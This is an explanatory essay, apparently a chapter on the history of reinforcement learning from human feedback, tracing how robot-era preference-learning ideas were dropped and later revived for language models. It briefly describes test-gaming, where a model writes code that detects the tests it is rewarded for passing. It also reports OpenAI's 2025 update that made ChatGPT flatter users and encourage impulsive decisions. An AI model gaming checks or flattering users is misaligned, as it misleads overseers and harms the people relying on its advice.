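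The older use of the method continued. Kaufmann and colleagues list robotics and games among its applications, alongside language models, images and music. But most people who encounter a machine trained on human judgements now do so through a chatbot that other people have trained.

Public grants had paid for much of the robot work. All the researchers on the three text papers worked at OpenAI when they did the research, and none of the papers lists a public grant. The company paid for thousands of hours of labelling in 2020 alone, compared with about five hours for an Atari game in 2017. It also had real requests from its own customers, which a grant could not have provided.

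Company funding fits the new aim, because a firm that sells access to one model needs it to suit many customers. But funding does not fully explain the change, since OpenAI and DeepMind also paid for the 2017 experiment, which still aimed to let non-experts teach agents. The abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 probably mattered at least as much, because they made a general assistant look possible.

### What the reference lists kept

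In 2017, Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier works on human ratings and rankings, but the three text papers cite none of them. They also omit the German framework of 2012, the Orsay paper of 2014 and TAMER, which the 2017 paper cites separately.

All three text papers cite the 2017 experiment, so a reader can reach the European and Japanese work by following two citations. Because the papers share authors with that experiment, some of the people involved certainly knew of the earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues mention a "long history" of learning from people through interaction, but cite only recent examples. Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cite papers from 2017 and 2018, which dates the method six years later than the first preference-based reinforcement learning.

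Stiennon and colleagues instead trace their reward model to research on ranking search results, including work that learned from users' clicks. The only robotics paper they cite on learned rewards, from 2019, had also found that too much training on a learned reward makes performance worse.

One paper with a European connection appears in all three lists. In *Better rewards yield better summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm, Iryna Gurevych and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. Gurevych's laboratory is at the Technical University of Darmstadt, but it studies language, so the citation does not show that ideas from Darmstadt's robotics research reached OpenAI through this paper.

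Lambert's book on RLHF has a similar gap. Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, the history chapter in the publisher's edition, divides the subject into work up to 2018, language models from 2019 to 2022, and the period since ChatGPT. It deliberately concentrates on research that led to ChatGPT and refers readers to surveys for the rest. Lambert's longer account, in *The Nature of Preferences*, runs from a 1662 book on logic through utilitarian philosophy, animal psychology and control theory to deep learning, but does not discuss the European and Japanese robots. This selection is reasonable for a book that teaches people to train language models, but readers could easily conclude that learning from comparisons began with neural networks.

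### AI judges and answers a program can check

By 2025 and 2026, people were no longer the only source of rewards. Lambert attributes the success of preference data partly to how easy it is to tell a good answer from a bad one, both for people and for AI models that supervise data collection. For example, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives a language model a conversation and two possible replies, then asks which one better satisfies a single principle, regardless of their other qualities. The model may answer only "A" or "B".

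Asking about one principle at a time avoids a problem that Ziegler and colleagues had noticed. Their labellers often had to choose between, say, an inaccurate summary and an incomplete one, and people weighed the faults differently. The developer now has to decide how to weight each principle, much as robot designers once adjusted the weights in a reward function.

Like the simulated teachers in earlier robot research, an AI judge can answer far more questions than a person. But a simulated teacher's answers usually came from a known reward, so researchers could check whether the robot had learned it. Nobody has a formula for what makes an explanation good. If an AI judge scores long answers too highly, it may do so in every comparison, and collecting more of its judgements will not correct the error.

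For some tasks, no judge is necessary. Lambert lists reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as a stage of training alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning, and links it to better reasoning in models such as OpenAI's o1. In the simplest version,

reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

If the question is 17 × 24, a program checks whether the model's answer is 408. The model can try thousands of ways of reasoning, and the program checks every answer equally thoroughly.

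An automatic check is a reward function written by a programmer, which the robot researchers had tried to avoid, and it has the same weakness as the vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor. A model that is rewarded when its software passes a set of tests could write code that detects those tests and works for nothing else. Automatic checks also need a right answer to check against. To decide which of two poems is better or which explanation has the kinder tone, developers still have to get a judgement from either people or another model.

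## Which robot-era ideas were dropped, and what happened when they returned

Standard training of language models on human feedback leaves out five ideas from the robot era: letting the learner choose its own questions, estimating how reliable each judge is, learning a separate reward for each person, allowing for preferences that fit no single scale, and learning from how users react. Researchers and companies have since tried all five on language models. Some had become unnecessary because something else now serves the same purpose. Others addressed problems that language models still have, so dropping them was a loss.

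### Choosing questions when labels are cheap

An Orsay robot could ask only a few dozen questions, so it mattered which ones it asked. OpenAI could pay for tens of thousands of comparisons, so it had less need to choose them carefully. The 2017 experiment had also given it little reason to do so, since picking clips on which the reward models disagreed made some results worse.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still helps to choose comparisons carefully. Language models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge compared some of the pairs, and direct preference optimisation updated the model before the next round. One version picked pairs at random. The other chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Careful choice had no consistent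 advantage over random choice, and made each round take about 20 times as long.

The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed during training. With one judge, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points when the pairs were random and stayed the same when the program chose them. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection rule, but they suggest that choosing pairs carefully adds little for stronger models, because these models have already learned so much that almost any pair of their answers is useful.

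In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of answers. Thirty open models answered each prompt, each rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers then used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the percentage-point gains over the starting model for five of the rules.

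| How the program chose the two answers | Answers to judge per prompt | Language model's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One from a large model, one from a small model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

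The second and third rules come from earlier research on active querying, and both produced a worse language model than random choice did. The third tends to pair two strong answers, and a preference between them teaches the model little. At Orsay, Akrour and colleagues had found a related problem, that teachers made most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Rules that chose pairs with a large gap between the answers did much better, producing a better language model from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did from 60,000.

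Oh's team also looked for large gaps but found no benefit. A likely reason is that all of its answers came from the model being trained, whereas the 30 models in the other study differed greatly in ability.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that careful questions have become unnecessary for ordinary prompts. The program always labelled a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, with no judgement of the answers themselves. But the same pairs produced a poor reward model and worked much less well with two other training methods. This approach also needs a model that is already better at the task.

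In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind reported a large gain in efficiency from a method close to that of 2017. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small reward networks, in place of the three reward models of 2017, predicted which answer in each pair would be preferred. The system then asked about the pair on which the networks disagreed most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it chose the answers "positive" and "neutral" over two that both meant "positive".

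With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched standard training on 200,000. Choosing pairs carefully explains only part of the reduction. The system also kept updating both the language model and the reward model as comparisons came in, while the standard system collected all its comparisons on answers from the starting model. This continual updating worked much better than standard training even with randomly chosen pairs. The researchers' projected thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons extrapolates far beyond the data.

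This experiment used another reward model, trained on real human feedback, in place of a person. That model's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which was also built into the learner, so the experiment has the same weakness as most of the Orsay tests.

### When the judge is an expert

The argument against choosing questions carefully depends on people answering quickly. At about four seconds each, as for the video clips in 2017, 200,000 comparisons would take about 220 hours. If a lawyer needs half an hour to compare two analyses of a contract, the same number would take 100,000 hours, and a tenfold reduction in comparisons would save 90,000 of them.

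This is becoming a practical problem. Melikidze's team notes that human judgements are expensive in expert fields and in languages with little data. Asghari and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, many answers will become too complex for people to compare unaided. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better, and the person could check the explanation.

However, all three experiments used AI judges or a simulated person, so they do not show how much expert time choosing questions carefully would save. The rule that worked best might be the wrong one for experts. It favours pairs with a clear difference in quality, which a less qualified judge could often compare, but an expert is most valuable when two answers look equally convincing and one contains a subtle error.

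### Which judges to trust

The Orsay robots were designed to allow for a teacher's mistakes, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on screening and training its labellers. Most of OpenAI's comparisons between summaries were each judged by only one labeller, which made it hard to estimate a labeller's reliability from the answers themselves.

Public datasets may contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (a 2026 paper) uses statistical methods to estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, are wrong, though some of those labels may reflect real differences of opinion.

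Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated how reliable each of 227 people was from their 10,461 comparisons, with several people judging each pair. Their technique, which dates from 1979, estimates the right answer to each comparison, calculates how often each person agrees with those estimates, and then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the more reliable people. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

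Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and prefers answer A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and prefer answer B. A majority vote would choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4,

so there is an 80% chance that A is better.

The program also gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable people disagree. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. The program classified 29% of the pairs as ties and left them out, whereas simple averaging had classified 12% as ties.

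The researchers compared the new method with ordinary training across two datasets, two language models, three training methods and three measures of quality, for a total of 36 comparisons. The new method did better in 32 and slightly worse in four, with a median gain of 1.6 percentage points. Every gain above about three points came with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that has no reference policy. On one dataset, ordinary SimPO reduced a model's win rate against GPT-4 from 32% to 12%. With the new method the win rate was 26%, still below its starting point.

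Reliability scores therefore help a little when training is going well and much more when it is going badly. One obstacle to using them is that few public datasets include several judgements of the same pair. One of the two datasets in this study also did not identify the judges, so the researchers used each judgement's position in the list as a substitute for the judge's identity.

More seriously, the method assumes each comparison has one right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (a 2026 paper) points out that standard training makes a similar assumption, treating disagreement as error when it may reflect different values. Some people may also have no real preference until they are asked for one in a labelling task. If a labeller consistently prefers short answers and most others like long ones, the program may treat that labeller as unreliable. This could not happen with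 the Orsay robots, because they were supposed to learn one teacher's taste.

### A reward for each user

Standard training needs thousands of comparisons, far more than most users would provide, so developers pool people's choices into a single reward for everybody. Companies now usually personalise a chatbot by adding information about the user to its prompt.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduced the number of comparisons by learning what users have in common first. Their program learns a few base scores from many people's choices. Each person's reward is then a weighted sum of these scores:

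reward for user i = λᵢ₁ × φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂ × φ₂(x, y) + …,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, the φs are the shared base scores and the λs are the user's own weights. The Orsay robots used the same kind of weighted sum.

Suppose there are two base scores, one for detail and one for warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while answer B scores 0 and 1. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.5, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts an 82% chance that this user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 2, the chance is only 17%. (The base scores the program learns need not have such clear meanings.)

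A new user's answers had to determine only the weights, so 15 comparisons were enough. The program selected the pairs for which its remaining uncertainty about the weights mattered most. Choosing questions carefully makes sense for the same reason as at Orsay, since few people will answer hundreds of them to set up a chatbot. In a test with 28 volunteers, the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

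That result does not show how much of the improvement came from personalisation, since training on everybody's preferences might also have produced better answers than the default. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a much larger test that included a comparison between personal and pooled training. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models at once without knowing which was which, and rated them out of 100.

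| Model | Chosen as best after the first answer | Rating compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with settings for this person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| General model | 22.0% | 0 |
| General model with a description of this person in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and personal settings added only about 1.5 points. The descriptions did worse than no personalisation, mainly because they led to shorter answers. The age of the ratings is probably not the main reason personal settings added so little, because 92% of participants said the preferences they had described two years earlier still applied.

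People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or current methods may be bad at learning the differences. *Personalized RewardBench* (a 2026 benchmark) supports the second possibility. It uses pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and the best current reward models struggled to choose between them.

Part of the difficulty is that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of people are in a group, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (a 2026 paper) explains. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If the records don't show which choices came from the same person, every pair splits 50-50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the two types.

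*PRISM-X* also tested the use of simulated teachers, a practice that goes back to the robot research. GPT-4o played each participant, based on that person's profile. It put the four models in nearly the right order overall. But it picked the participant's favourite just 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32% when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to find the model that most people like, but they are poor substitutes for real people when testing whether a system has learned what one person wants.

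### Preferences that fit no single scale

The German researchers objected that some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, and that preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard reward-model training for text ignores both problems, partly because it is convenient to give each answer a single score. Ranking 16 answers this way takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons.

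Circles are common in theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers a group whose members each rank three answers. If every mixture of the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 6% of mixtures produce a circle. With more answers, at least one circle becomes almost certain under the paper's assumptions about how people rank them.

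*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found circular preferences for 57% of prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers treated five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, as voters and compared 20 answers to each prompt. A circle among the worst answers would count even if all five voters agreed on the best one.

Nash learning handles circles by looking for an equilibrium instead of the highest score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combined this kind of training with a preference model that has an ordinary score and a circular part:

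strength of preference for A over B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B).

In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and c(A, B) is the sine of the angle from A to B. If three answers are 120 degrees apart, c is 0.87 for each answer against the next, so with equal scores each has a 70% chance of beating the next. A fourth answer with a score 3 points higher would beat each of them at least 88% of the time, because c can reduce its lead by at most 1. The ordinary score lets the model represent a clear winner over three answers that tend to beat each other in a circle, which the circular part can't always do alone.

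The combined model scored 57.6% and Bradley–Terry 55.9% on a benchmark that mostly asks reward models to pick the best of four answers. With a larger underlying model, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. The researchers also emphasised the combined model's better results on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger underlying model those scores were 74.51% and 73.53%, which matches a difference of one question out of 102 (76 correct against 75).

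They then trained a 9-billion-parameter language model and had an AI judge compare its answers with those of a standard opponent. Its win rate rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with equilibrium training and an ordinary Bradley–Terry score, and to 52.2% with the full method. About three quarters of the full gain therefore came without modelling circular preferences.

So far, a single score seems to be a good approximation for typical chatbot answers, and adding the circular part improves it modestly. The circular part might matter more on subjects where groups disagree strongly, but these tests did not measure that.

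Unlike the German framework, standard text training has no separate way to represent incomparability, where nobody can rank two answers. Huang and colleagues still predict a probability for every pair, and a prediction of 50% could mean that the answers are equally good, that half of people strongly prefer each one, or that nobody can rank them. Medical advice still involves such choices, so the idea is still needed even though it was lost.

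### Thumbs up and flattery

ATR's robot and NTT's quiz agent learned from their users' reactions, whereas the first papers on learning rewards for text relied on paid labellers. Chatbot users also react to answers, and their reactions cost almost nothing to collect.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

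OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the account does not show that the thumbs ratings alone caused the problem. Kirk and colleagues provide independent evidence that ratings can have this effect. In their experiment, training on people's ratings raised the models' flattery scores, assigned by an AI grader, by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models also did more to form a relationship with the user. When length and other traits were controlled for, each extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

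Better estimates of reliability would not solve this. A man who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant gives an honest thumbs-up, perhaps every time, but his immediate reaction is weak evidence of whether the advice will help him. The ATR program had similarly treated a participant's stare as a sign of comfort.

Unintended reactions are even harder to interpret. In *PRISM-X*, the model a person wrote to first, or typed the most to, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants rated the acceptability of personalisation based on deliberate feedback at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for personalisation based on things a system inferred about them. Physical reactions, the kind of signal ATR used, were among the least acceptable.

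OpenAI still said thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' reactions can reveal faults that labellers never see, but they need to be checked against a source that does not depend on pleasing the user.

### Preference training returns to robots

In 2025 and 2026, researchers brought preference training back to robots through vision-language-action models. These turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the blocks in a line" into movements. Most build on models already trained on images and text, so methods from language-model training carry over easily.

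Wulff, Tavella and colleagues at the University of Manchester wanted a robot's description of what it is doing to match its movements (*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, 2026). One model breaks the instruction into small steps, such as moving the green circle towards the green star, and another turns each step into movements. The system produces several combinations of description and movement. A separate scoring model picks the best and worst matches, and SimPO trains the first model to prefer the best one.

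The result was about as good as ordinary training on human descriptions, but people made no comparisons in the preference stage. The scoring model had learned from human descriptions of robot movements, and its "preferences" were the higher and lower of its scores. This suits questions of accuracy, such as whether a description is true, but it would not help a robot learn how close somebody wants it to stand.

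In *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), people assist the robot while it is in use, and preference training then helps it improve. *Robometer* (2026) is closer to the Orsay approach, because it trains a general reward model for robots on comparisons of whole trajectories. *VISTA* (2026) uses preference training to make a robot's movements depend more closely on what its camera shows.

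Their references show that language-model research now strongly influences the field. *VISTA* cites direct preference optimisation. The paper on human assistance cites the 2017 experiment, Anthropic's work on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and KTO, another language-model method.

Some robotics papers still cite the field's earlier work. *Robometer* cites the 2017 experiment and a 2018 paper on learning from people's physical corrections of a robot. *JevVLA* (October 2026) cites the 2017 experiment and a 2013 paper on learning preferences about a robot arm's trajectories. The 2013 and 2018 papers are both American, so these citations are evidence that robotics researchers still know their field's earlier work on learning from people, but not that the ideas came from the European and Japanese work.

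A clearer European link appears in research on simulated robots. Rajaram and Sinz, who work in Göttingen, wrote *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) with Cotton. The paper cites the 2017 Darmstadt survey alongside the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment and several language-model papers, and uses the survey to explain why preferences are hard to represent accurately from limited data.

Their method also returns to the problem of mistaken judges, but without estimating anyone's reliability. It puts all the preferred trajectories in one group and all the rejected ones in another, ignoring how they were paired for comparison. A neural network learns what the preferred trajectories have in common, and the robot's reward depends on how closely its behavior resembles them. A few wrong labels change the group only slightly. Performance stayed steady when the researchers corrupted up to 20% of the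 labels, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular tasks. At 40%, every method performed worse.
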